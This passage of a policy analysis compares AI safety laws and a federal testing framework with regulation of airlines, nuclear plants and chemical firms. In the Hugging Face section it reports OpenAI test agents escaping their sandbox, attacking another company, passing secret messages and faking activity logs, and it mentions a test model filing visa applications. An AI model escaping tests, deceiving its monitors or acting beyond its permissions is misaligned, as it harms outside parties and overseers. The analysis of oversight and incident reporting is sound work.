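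If the reports are accurate, that last rule would be a real gain for safety. Developers often use new models internally for some time before release, and OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face partly involved a model the public had never seen. The government will not confirm the rule, which is strange because it would be the framework's best feature.

The tests may have to stay secret, because developers could train a model to do badly on a published test. The administration has no such reason to withhold the definition of a covered model, the time limits or the way a company can contest a decision, because publishing these would not reveal any test questions.

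Small developers have the most obvious reason to complain. Fortune listed some smaller companies among those at the August meeting, but Nolan's source said that only a few firms were present when officials discussed the framework. Just Security reports that the law firm A&O Shearman advised clients to approach agencies early if they wanted to become trusted partners, which is easier for a company with an office in Washington.

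The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some makers of these models fear that customers will prefer closed models that the government has reviewed, and they are unsure whether they could volunteer for a review. Others might welcome the lighter treatment. The omission also matters for security because the Chinese models that most worry American officials are largely open-weight.

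Courts can do little with a secret standard. A developer that delays a product because an official asked it to has no order to challenge. When victims of an AI accident sue, as in the class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, a court may have to decide what a careful developer would have done. Either side could use a published federal standard to argue that point, but not an unpublished one. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it was unclear which laws applied.

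Congress doesn't know what the testing framework requires either, and several senators wrote to the administration to ask. Representative Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to run such reviews, where people can see and question them. The September accord leaves open writing voluntary steps into law once they have been shown to work, but legislators can't judge whether the framework has worked without knowing what it requires. Trump also opposes federal AI legislation, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, has called consensus on it "elusive".

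Allied governments also do not know whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other countries. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed this among the unknowns in October. The question mattered in practice because a month earlier the White House had asked developers to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished with them.

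### Does fear make companies more candid?

Fear of penalties encourages a company to report a problem only if the company expects officials to punish hiding it more harshly than reporting it.

In October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This sounds like a threat against concealing incidents, which should help. The task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, a State Department spokesman told Gold (2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Whether such warnings improve reporting will depend on how the task force treats the next company that reports an incident.

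The export controls sent a worse signal. Anthropic announced in April what Mythos could do, and in June it had to shut the model down. Whatever the Commerce Department's reasons, a rival could easily conclude that the developer most open about its model's dangers had suffered the most for it.

Yet in late July and early August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. Anthropic reported three such companies. These disclosures are some evidence against the idea that sanctions silence the industry, but not very strong evidence, because each break-in had a victim who might have reported it anyway. The internal warnings at OpenAI involved no outside victim, and they became public only because the New York Times saw company emails.

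Bresnick, of Georgetown's CSET, told Fortune (2026) that Trump's "helter-skelter approach" to regulation was having "a chilling effect on the industry". He was talking about business, but the same unpredictability should also make companies less candid with the government. A company can plan around a severe rule if it knows the rule, but when it can't tell which test result might lose it a product, its lawyers have a reason to examine every result before anyone calls CAISI.

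Fear would most likely lead developers to delay, which outsiders would find hard to detect. Each developer decides when to ask whether its model is covered, and the framework reportedly encourages submitting a version close to launch. Testing a nearly finished model is more accurate because officials examine what customers will get. But by then the company may have used the model internally for months and promised it to customers, so any warning would come when acting on it is most expensive.

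## What do AI safety laws require, and what have they produced so far?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require the most capable developers to write a safety framework and report serious incidents. None of these laws requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. Only the California and EU laws were in force in 2026, so their record is short. It includes one serious test, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. California officials concluded that their law had not required OpenAI to report the break-in.

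### Laws that leave the plan to the developer

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes and finds the same core in all of them. Each calls for a developer to write a safety framework, assess its models for dangerous capabilities, take measures to reduce the risks, and publish some version of the framework. They differ mostly in who has to do this and who checks compliance.

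| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers above a computing threshold; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" |
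| Safety framework | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish | Code signatories supply one to the EU AI Office |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Required | Deadline depends on severity |
| Outside audit | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used outside evaluators | Optional, with the same disclosure | Annual, from 2028 | The Act does not require one |
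| Start of duties | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 | August 2025 |
| Enforcement, December 2026 | Attorney general can seek penalties | Registration open, duties not yet in force | Not yet in force | Commission's power to fine began in August 2026 |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the New York dates and deadlines. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. According to CSIS, early versions of the RAISE Act required outside audits until fierce opposition forced their removal, and California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote.

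The EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and it can also designate smaller models as posing such risk. The American laws focus on disasters with many deaths or at least $1 billion in damage, while the EU also counts large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights.

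SB 53 sets no test that a model must pass and, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, prescribes no particular standards. Developers only have to describe what, if anything, they do about catastrophic risks. Scholars call this management-based regulation, because the law requires a firm to plan, document and check its own risk controls without prescribing them. This approach suits a technology that changes quickly, but it makes the law heavily dependent on the quality of firms' plans, and it has had mixed results in other industries.

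American penalties are small. The law firm O'Melveny puts California's maximum at $1 million per violation, and New York's maximum for a first violation is the same. For the smallest company that SB 53 treats as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A California fine alone is unlikely to outweigh the cost of delaying a release, though bad publicity or a lawsuit might.

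Parts of SB 53 resemble dialogue, except that the developer can't opt out. Large developers must regularly send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes these summaries as quarterly and notes that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what a developer must disclose about internal use. The summaries are confidential, and the bill text published by the law firm Sidley exempts incident reports from public-records requests. Incident reports can also be very brief. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires developers to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and to state whether internal use of a model was involved.

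### How much do the frameworks commit anyone to?

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI developers promised to write safety frameworks, and twelve companies had published them before SB 53 took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

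| Part of the framework | Median score | Score if one company adopted every best practice found among the twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, including who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Low marks are not very surprising when such a young industry is judged by a nuclear power station's standards. The scorers also work for SaferAI, which helped write the standard they used. The right-hand column is harder to excuse, because at least one AI company had already made each of those promises. A developer could therefore score three times the median by adopting its rivals' promises.

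Most of the twelve companies scored close to zero on looking for kinds of danger they had not already listed. All scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, because they used words such as "severe" without giving anything to measure. Seven scored zero on internal audit. The companies' plans for keeping control of an AI system that acts against instructions mostly described research still to be done. That looks worse after the events of July 2026 than when Stelling and colleagues wrote.

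They scored what the frameworks promised, so a company with good practices would score badly if its framework promised little. But a regulator can enforce only what the framework says. SB 53 may even encourage vagueness, because it penalises a developer for breaking its own framework. A company that writes that it "may consider" pausing development can hardly violate that commitment. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

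The study came out in December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, so it provides a baseline but can't show whether the law has improved anything. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, found in its 2026 index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development in certain circumstances, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 allows a developer to rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This addresses one of Stelling and colleagues' complaints, that outsiders often couldn't tell a sensible revision from a weaker commitment, but developers can still weaken their commitments.

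### Reports filed, and what compliance costs

The public does not yet know how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53. The first annual report to the legislature on incidents the emergency office has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027, according to an official schedule, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". She also thought that when the law passed, none of the companies had models dangerous enough to trigger a report. A low number in January could therefore mean that few incidents occurred, that the law defines incidents narrowly, or that companies did not report them.

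None of these laws delays a release by making a company wait for approval, but supporters of dialogue still worry about the cost of compliance. The main direct cost is staff time, and companies that already had frameworks had done part of the work before the law arrived. Charnock and colleagues think that reporting test results for internally used models every 90 days would probably not be too burdensome, because developers already report such results when they release a model. They accept that the harder tests need a lot of computing power and are difficult to run reliably.

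Duplication may become a bigger burden in 2027, when a single accident could require notices to authorities in California, New York, Illinois and Brussels, under different definitions and deadlines. This partly supports Lehane's complaint about a patchwork, although nobody can measure the overlap until the New York and Illinois duties begin. Unlike OpenAI in 2025, CSIS sees the states as testing grounds whose results could shape a federal law. It notes that the most demanding proposals failed while more modest ones passed.

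### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. Agents running on the models got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

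Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. OpenAI made its own announcement on 21 July. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, and GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief, reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities. The informal channel therefore carried some information, but outsiders can't tell how much officials learned, or whether they learned it before the public did.

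No report of the hack came through California's formal channel. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported his remark and a statement from his office that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

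The wording of the law explains most of this. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the incidents that a developer must report:

- tampering with a model that causes serious harm
- a catastrophic risk that comes true
- a loss of control that causes injury or major property damage
- a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The last item looks closer to what happened, since the evaluation group METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. But SB 53 makes an exception for behaviour during evaluations, and OpenAI's agents had escaped from one. The exception is sensible when a test stays inside the laboratory, because developers should be free to provoke bad behaviour to study it, but it makes much less sense when another company has to clean up its servers afterwards.

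METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated because OpenAI allowed them to. Their inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. At the company's request, they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought they had done a good job but had said almost nothing about OpenAI's failures as an organisation.

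State prosecutors had fewer reasons to be accommodating. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama issued a subpoena later that month, according to its attorney general's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California opened its own investigation and sued OpenAI on 16 November.

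California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls on its experiments, and that it tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had already escaped, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

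OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance statute, both much older than SB 53. Unfair competition claims can rest on breaches of other statutes, so the case could still involve SB 53. But the most serious legal action over an AI accident in California could begin without a law about AI.

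### How the facts came out

Defenders of legal duties say that they bring facts to light. At Hugging Face and in related incidents, the facts emerged in several ways.

| Fact | How it became known | Did SB 53 require a report? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced it | No |
| OpenAI's models were responsible | OpenAI announced it | No |
| About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack | METR and Redwood investigated with OpenAI's permission | No |
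| Agents linked to OpenAI had hijacked a German website in May | Reuters reported it in September | No |
| OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | OpenAI told the attorney general's office, which put it in the complaint | No, but the office was investigating and had issued subpoenas |

Much of this list came from OpenAI's own announcement and the access it gave METR, which supporters of dialogue could fairly cite. But Hugging Face had already made the break-in public, which left OpenAI little room to stay silent. An investigation with legal force produced the figure of more than 80, the most useful fact for judging how common the problem is. Even so, the complaint describes OpenAI's answers to the subpoenas as a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, even a prosecutor with subpoenas had failed to get a full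 list of incidents four months after the attack.

The laws' defenders claim something more modest than accident prevention. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better laws later. Legislators risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and being too late if they wait. So the law trusts companies to design their own safety practices, makes them disclose evidence, and gives officials ways to verify it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, arguing that detailed rules can't keep up with the technology. This support is notable because the same think tank published Lyons's case against government vetting.

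On this reading, the Hugging Face case exposed a poorly written definition, which legislators can fix. GovAI recommends that laws cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, require independent investigations of serious cases, and specify which records developers must keep. OpenAI itself has asked California to strengthen SB 53.

Critics think the law was too weak from the start. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had earlier written SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, and Calvin argued that the bill could have led to measures that prevented it. They may be right about the reporting, but it is much less certain that the bill would have prevented the break-in, because an annual audit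 could easily have missed a flaw in one test environment, and the bill's opponents never saw how companies would have complied. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation.

Other critics object that SB 53 ignores disinformation, discrimination and environmental damage (CalMatters, 2025). *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) raises concerns about smaller models that anyone can download. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that such models could power a self-spreading computer worm. SB 53 is aimed at companies with $500 million in revenue, so it would not reach most people who might build such a worm.

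Both dialogue and reporting laws depend on developers noticing incidents, and OpenAI could not promptly report a loss of control that it hadn't noticed. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring can report later than one with good monitoring. OpenAI's agreements with CAISI and the British institute did not prevent the break-in, because they exist mainly to examine models that the company hands over, and the failure was in how it ran its own tests. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports testimony to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. A law that required developers to monitor their tests, and let outsiders check the monitoring, would address poor monitoring more directly than a shorter reporting deadline.

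*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published two days after the lawsuit, recommends that California set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and release. It also recommends expanding incident reporting and letting the state limit AI systems that design their own successors. Developers would need a verified way to shut down their models, and the state could order them to use it in an emergency. SB 1047 had included a shutdown duty for developers, but CSIS found none in the newer bills from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. Newsom has already signed two related laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent bodies to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. The November proposals are only recommendations, and Newsom leaves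 office in January 2027.

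## What happened in other industries that relied on cooperation, rules or both?

AI laws are too new for anyone to know whether they prevent accidents, and nobody has measured how much harm confidential talks between developers and governments prevent. Other industries have relied on cooperation or rules for decades, and economists have enough data on some to estimate the effects. Cooperation has its best record among airlines and nuclear operators, whose regulators could ground or close them. Chemical companies made promises to a trade association that penalised nobody, and their pollution fell no faster as a result, though they may have had fewer accidents.

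### Airlines that share their mistakes

After two airliner crashes killed 340 people in the United States in 1996, a White House commission under Vice President Al Gore looked for ways to prevent more. In February 1997, it called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years (Matthews, 2007, *A Stellar CAST*). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, joined manufacturers and airlines in what became the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. The team works out which causes of accidents kill the most people and devises remedies, which airlines adopt voluntarily.

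Some of aviation's safety information comes from pilots and other airline employees, who can report their own mistakes confidentially and usually escape punishment if the mistakes were honest. The space agency NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots, runs one of the reporting systems. The American road safety agency, NHTSA (2016), credits such programmes with improving airlines' training, operations and maintenance. Airlines also share data from flight recorders, which can reveal mistakes that nobody reported.

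The Commercial Aviation Safety Team has agreed to measure "fatality risk" in full planeloads, so a crash that kills half the people on board counts as half a planeload. Its *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) covers 65 accidents that killed someone or destroyed an aircraft, which add up to 13.9 full planeloads.

Fatality risk in American commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*. The agency credits the joint team "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", and doesn't say how much each contributed. For example, pilots now very rarely fly a working airliner into a hillside. The team worked on that problem, but during the same decade the FAA also required airliners to carry equipment that warns of approaching terrain.

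A similar committee for private flying has been much less successful. Flying's *Have FAA/Industry Safety Efforts Worked?* reports that the airlines' fatal accident rate, a slightly different measure, fell 74%, while general aviation, which consists largely of private pilots in small aircraft, did not improve significantly. The same agency took part in both efforts, but an airline can change its procedures and retrain every pilot it employs, while a committee can only advise thousands of private owners. Frontier developers are like airlines in this respect, because a handful of companies could carry out whatever they agreed.

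### Thousands of close encounters near Reagan airport

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was on a charted route that passed under the approach to a runway. Even at the maximum recommended altitude, a helicopter over the Potomac's eastern shore would have passed only about 75 feet below a landing aircraft. Homendy (2026) gave Congress these findings in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, as head of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

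Several systems had been collecting evidence of the danger for years. In a presentation to the board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026) compared their data on aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport.

| What the system recorded | How often |
|---|---|
| Close calls that people reported | More than 18 a year |
| Cockpit alarms telling airline pilots to avoid another aircraft | 15 a month |
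| Aircraft within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 a month |
| Aircraft within 1,000 feet of each other | 65.6 a month |
| Aircraft within 500 feet of each other | 5.6 a month |

The two bottom rows come from a single radar-based system, which recorded 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet between January 2018 and February 2025. It also showed that 49% of helicopters on the route exceeded its altitude limits at least once. The figure that became best known after the crash was 15,214 "close-proximity events" between October 2021 and December 2024, or 390 a month (FlightGlobal, 2025). People voluntarily reported about one and a half close calls a month, so their reports gave a poor idea of how often aircraft came close.

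The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter, and access to the data varied by system. Helicopter operators didn't know that their flights were setting off alarms in airliners. The Army's safety system contained no near misses for the area, because few Army crews reported voluntarily and the Army had no programme for monitoring helicopter flight data. Homendy told reporters that the close-proximity data came from a voluntary system that the FAA "could have used any time".

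People had also raised the problem directly. An informal working group of helicopter operators and officials proposed changes to the route, but the FAA didn't adopt them. A contractor who spent nine months checking the control tower's work told its manager that he was worried about conflicts with helicopter routes. In 2023, the regional control centre asked for fewer arrivals per hour, and a manager there later told investigators that the request went no higher because it was "too political". Price found that air traffic staff feared retaliation if they raised safety concerns, a problem that confidential reporting is supposed to solve.

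This is weak evidence for formal rules, because the FAA also had a rule that should have exposed the danger. Its own order required officials to review every helicopter route once a year. The agency could not show investigators any record of a review of this route, and Homendy says there is no evidence that one took place. The FAA was supposed to enforce that duty on itself. It also required less of its air traffic organisation than of the airlines, which had to collect information about hazards and share it with outsiders.

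The collision gives some support to the Frontier Model Forum's warning that too many reports can bury the serious ones. An alarm for controllers went off about 20 seconds before the impact, and the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet. But controllers heard such alarms constantly. Research that Homendy cites found that 81–87% of them were false or unhelpful, and suggests that controllers may become less responsive as a result. This is a problem for controllers because they have only seconds to react. An analyst looking at a year of radar data has time to sort the harmless encounters from the dangerous ones, so the lesson for AI incident reports is mainly that someone must have the job of sorting them.

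The FAA restricted helicopter flights immediately after the accident. On 11 March the NTSB publicly called the separation an "intolerable risk" and urged the agency to close that part of the route whenever the runway was in use. Three days later, the FAA removed that section from the charts. The NTSB can't order the FAA to do anything, but it can investigate without the FAA's permission and publish what it finds. METR and Redwood had no such independence when they investigated OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face.

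### Boeing checks its own aircraft

Formal rules bar an aircraft maker from selling an airliner until the FAA certifies it. But the FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new design, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to do much of the checking on its behalf.

The FAA delegated some of the work of certifying Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing itself. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Faulty readings led to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. In 2020, after an 18-month investigation, the House of Representatives' transportation committee concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA and that delegating certification work had created conflicts of interest. In a settlement with prosecutors in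 January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. As a result, pilots' manuals didn't mention the software.

The two men had misled the FAA's own staff, so taking back the delegated work would not have solved the whole problem. FAA officials also needed to test the software themselves, or know enough to notice when a company's description of it was incomplete. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in December 2020.

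Governments are also short of experts on frontier AI, and AI laws rely even more on developers' own judgement. The British institute's tests of the two Astra models are the kind of independent check that would have helped the FAA.

### Nuclear operators inspect one another

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators feared that another accident at any plant might lead the public to demand that all plants close. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. It sends teams, including people from other companies' plants, to watch how a plant's staff work and compare it with the best practice elsewhere. The plant's managers receive the assessment in confidence, and managers at other companies put pressure on those who do badly.

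INPO is probably the closest model for a serious version of industry-led dialogue in AI. Like nuclear operators, frontier developers are few, and a disaster at one could bring heavy restrictions on the rest. The Frontier Model Forum's members share information but don't send engineers to inspect one another's laboratories. They would find that harder than nuclear operators did, because most electricity companies had regional monopolies in INPO's early years. A visiting engineer could learn a plant's secrets without helping a competitor take its customers.

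INPO also has a powerful regulator behind it. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), note that INPO had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Ignoring INPO's private criticism could therefore lead to a government inspection and even a shutdown. This arrangement resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, with the industry itself doing most of the persuading.

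The United States has had no meltdown at a commercial reactor since INPO began work, but it's hard to say how much credit INPO deserves. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's research on chemical companies, points out that when nearly every firm in an industry joins a programme at the same time, there are no non-members to compare them with. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. And the peer reviews have missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. Both INPO and government inspectors had visited in the preceding years without catching it.

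### The chemical industry's promises

Chemical companies also acted after a disaster, the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. By 1990, only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry. The industry's American trade association launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Members had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices, including ones for preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

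The codes listed what companies had to manage but set no specific targets. A firm had to reduce its waste continually, for example, but it chose by how much. It assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. No outsider had to check it, and by the time of King and Lenox's study the association had never expelled a member for falling short of the codes. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks work in much the same way, although the companies publish them.

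Unlike INPO, Responsible Care left many companies outside, so researchers could compare members with non-members. King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database of the toxic chemicals that factories report releasing. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

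Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to join. After joining, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. The difference was statistically significant in King and Lenox's main models, but not in a stricter one that compared each company only with itself over time. Few companies joined or left during those years, so the stricter model had little change in membership to measure. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme made members worse, but more confident that it didn't make them better. Members improved no faster in the 1990s than they had before the programme, while the rest of the industry improved faster than before.

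The slow progress might be because companies with especially stubborn pollution problems were more likely to join the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to remove this bias in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, a study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Part of their method relied on pressure on a company's other plants. If local pressure forced a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, it could join Responsible Care at less extra cost, and its plant in Louisiana would become a member too. The New Jersey pressure shouldn't directly affect pollution in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to come from the programme.

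By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar non-member plants. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so members lost nearly four years of progress. The size of this effect is uncertain, because in the earlier version, which used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, most results showed no effect and several showed a 7–9% increase in toxicity-weighted air pollution. Neither version found that the average member became cleaner. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a continuing dispute over voluntary pollution programmes in general, in which some economists have found that other programmes worked well.

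The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found something quite different when they studied accidents. In their slides on *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Member plants had 1.59 of these accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 elsewhere, but members also ran more hazardous plants. After allowing for this and for companies' reasons for joining, the researchers estimated that members had 1.32 accidents per 100 plants with the programme and would have had 4.31 without it, a reduction of 69%.

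That is a very large effect from a programme without penalties, and I-beam-solid evidence it is not.

The estimated 69% fall in accidents is statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level, and the programme had no clear effect on fatal accidents. A simpler method, which matched member plants with similar non-members, put the fall at 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, compared with 2.99 in the main model. The main model's predictions are also inconsistent. Without the programme, it predicts that members would have had 6.7 accidents of the kinds the codes covered per 100 plants, but only 4.31 accidents of all kinds, which is impossible because the second figure should include the first. Responsible Care may well have prevented accidents, but the 69% estimate is too unreliable to base policy on.

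Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's explanation for the contrast is more useful than their exact figures. Accidents cost a company money through lawsuits and insurance, and managers can prevent some of them cheaply by paying more attention. Workers help because they are the ones who get hurt. Cutting pollution often requires buying new equipment, and companies gained little from reducing the many chemicals in the federal database that were unregulated. On this account, a voluntary programme helps companies do what is already in their interest.

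The chemical industry eventually changed the programme. Terry Yosie of the trade association told the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the old codes had been replaced by a modernised management system and a compulsory security programme that outsiders would verify. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes usually have outside checks and face some pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. The studies of pollution and accidents stop before these changes could have had much effect, so their findings apply to promises that nobody checks.

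### Inspections and compulsory plans

Workplace safety has the best experimental evidence on formal rules, because regulators chose some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) covers California, where inspectors could impose penalties for violations. The same researchers later studied a much larger federal programme that used a lottery to select from workplaces with high injury rates. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for the federal study, reports the analysis planned in advance in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, and the published result is in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023).

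| Analysis | Workplaces | Estimated effect of an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | 409 inspected in California, and 409 similar ones that were not | 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs |
| Arnold Ventures | 13,251 in the federal lottery, 2001–2010 | 4% fewer serious injuries over about four years, or 0.8 per inspection |
| Johnson and colleagues | The federal programme | 9% fewer serious injuries over five years, or 2.4 per inspection |

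The California estimate is imprecise, and the true reduction in injuries could plausibly be anywhere from 2.1% to 17.7%. The federal result in the middle row narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, since there would be a 7% chance of seeing a difference that large if inspections did nothing. It probably understates the effect, because inspectors later visited 24% of the workplaces that had lost the lottery. None of the studies found that inspections reduced employment or put firms out of business.

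Together, the trials suggest that inspections probably reduce injuries, but by less than 10%. The effect is modest, but a federal inspection cost the government only about $3,400. Johnson and colleagues also calculated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors to the workplaces where they would prevent the most. The agency had years of injury records from thousands of workplaces to guide that choice, whereas an AI inspector would have no comparable records.

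Safety inspectors also know roughly what a dangerous machine looks like. AI laws instead mostly use management-based regulation, which lets companies write their own plans for managing risk. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) tested whether this approach reduced pollution. During the 1990s, 14 US states required factories to review how they used toxic chemicals and to set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. Bennear compared just over 31,000 factories across the country and found that those under planning laws cut their toxic releases by more than other factories did, and were more likely to change their production to create less waste.

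Bennear's results are encouraging for laws such as SB 53. But a factory manager who has to examine a process may find waste that was already costing money, and improvements that save money are the easiest kind to get from a plan. A developer that examines its own safeguards may find that it needs to delay its best model, which could reduce its revenue.

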